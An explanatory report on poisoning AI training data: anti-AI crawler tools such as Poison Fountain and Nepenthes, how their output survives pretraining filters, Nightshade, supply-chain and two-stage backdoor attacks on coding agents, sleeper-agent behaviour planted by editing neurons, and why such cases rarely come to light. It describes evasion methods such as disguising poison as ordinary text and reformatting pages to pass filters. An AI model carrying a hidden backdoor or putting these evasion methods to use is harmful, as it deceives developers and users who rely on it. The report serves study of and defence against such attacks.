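Some opponents of AI deliberately serve bad data to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies several tools that these opponents use. The Poison Fountain service produces text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Three researchers checked 322 of its documents and found errors in 68%. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, mainly to waste the crawlers' running time.

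The group ran the tools' output through filters modelled on those of three public pretraining datasets. The table shows how much survived.

| Source of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text did better than ordinary web pages on two of the three filters, partly because most ordinary pages aren't in English. None of the filters removed it for its errors. Most rejections came from a rule about how many words contain letters, which rejects genuine technical documentation even more often. Using a rebuilt maze, Zhang and colleagues raised the survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 0% to 91.9% by changing only the page format.

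The code filters passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, almost the same as the 95.0% pass rate for ordinary code from GitHub. This test assumes that someone uploads the bad code to a public repository, since the code filters don't take their input from web pages. Poisoned data from three published laboratory attacks also passed about as often as the clean originals, within 6.4 percentage points. As with outlier removal, an attacker can get past a filter by making the poison look ordinary.

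Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl archived 564 distinct documents of this output from three sites run by the tools' own developers: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. The group checked five other sites that activists had announced, including an independent copy of Poison Fountain, and found no tool output from any of them in the archive. Activists may talk about these tools more than they manage to use them against crawlers. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum.

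Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a dataset that developers can download and train on. They found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents. Its time stamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second, which leaves little doubt about where it came from. The group did not train any models on the tools' output, but a single page of nonsense in a dataset that large is unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

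### Three kinds of evidence

To show that someone poisoned a deployed model, an investigator needs evidence that the data was planted, that the developer trained on it, and that it changed the model's behaviour. The cases so far each lack at least one of these kinds of evidence, and which kind is missing varies between cases.

| Case | Planted? | In training data? | Behaviour changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
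| Nepenthes | Yes | One page in a released dataset | Not tested |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | In a web archive, not shown in a training set | Not tested |
| Nightshade | Widely downloaded, use not measured | Not shown | In the laboratory |
| Expired domains | No malicious case found | No malicious case found | In the laboratory |
| Web comments | Simulated | Simulated | In the laboratory |

Nightshade is a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. According to Zhang and colleagues, people downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release, and its developers showed that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt an image generator's response to a prompt. Later researchers found that simple processing, such as enlarging the pictures, weakens this kind of protection. Download figures don't show how many altered pictures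 artists published, or whether any developer trained a model on them.

Propaganda is harder to judge, particularly on the third question. A campaign may publish the same claim on many sites to persuade human readers, and crawlers collect it along with everything else. If a chatbot later repeats the claim, it may have learned it in training or found it in a web search. To tell which, an investigator would have to turn off the search function and compare the model with one trained without the campaign's pages. Graf and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained their own small models, but for a commercial model only the developer could do it.

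### More suppliers, more stages

Developers of AI agents depend on many outside suppliers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists ready-made models, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets as possible routes of attack. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security analysis from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

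Whether extra suppliers help the attacker depends on how many the attacker must compromise. Suppose a developer has ten suppliers, each with an independent 2% chance of being compromised. If any one of them is enough, the attacker's chance of success is about 18%. If the attack needs two particular suppliers, the chance is 0.04%.

Some attacks need more than one step. *Kerkoporta* (2026) used a two-stage process to plant backdoors in coding agents, and concluded that backdooring an agent requires a more complex attack than backdooring a chatbot. It also predicts that such attacks will become easier as coding tools and freely available models improve. Extra stages offer the least protection when one attacker controls them all, for example by fine-tuning a model at home and publishing it for others to download.

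Poison in pretraining data has to survive all the clean training that follows, while poison from a supplier who contributes at the end avoids most of it. Developers also train agents partly on recordings of other agents at work, which gives attackers a new route into the training data. If an instruction hidden on a web page misleads the agent being recorded, that agent's mistakes become training examples.

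An attacker who supplies the model doesn't need to tamper with any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons gave an agent a hidden behaviour, and that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. According to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026), Microsoft had not seen the technique used outside the laboratory. NIST would class this as model poisoning, and data filtering would not prevent it.

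Criminals have compromised AI suppliers in practice, but with conventional malicious software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software package for building agents, contained a program that stole login credentials for cloud and software development services. The program did not rely on a model learning anything, so this was not data poisoning, despite the headline. Stolen cloud credentials might let someone tamper with stored training data, but that would be a separate attack.

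### Why few cases come to light

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so its victims have little reason to investigate. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, because commercial developers don't publish what their crawlers collect. Even with access, they couldn't find Poison Fountain's output by searching for known text, because the service generates new text for every request. Zhang and colleagues had to identify it from records of which sites the crawler had visited.

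Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, adds that victims of sabotage are reluctant to admit it and attackers have no reason to publicize it, so the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about. If investigators caught one attack in ten, there would still be a 12% chance that they would miss all of 20 attacks. Nobody knows the actual detection rate for data poisoning, so we can't infer from the small number of known cases whether attacks are rare or well hidden.

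Better records of where data came from would help more than reading the data more closely. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page over time and treating newly added comments as suspect. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for activists' public announcements, which led them to all three sites whose output they found in Common Crawl. This method works for people who want attention but would miss covert attackers, who wouldn't announce anything.
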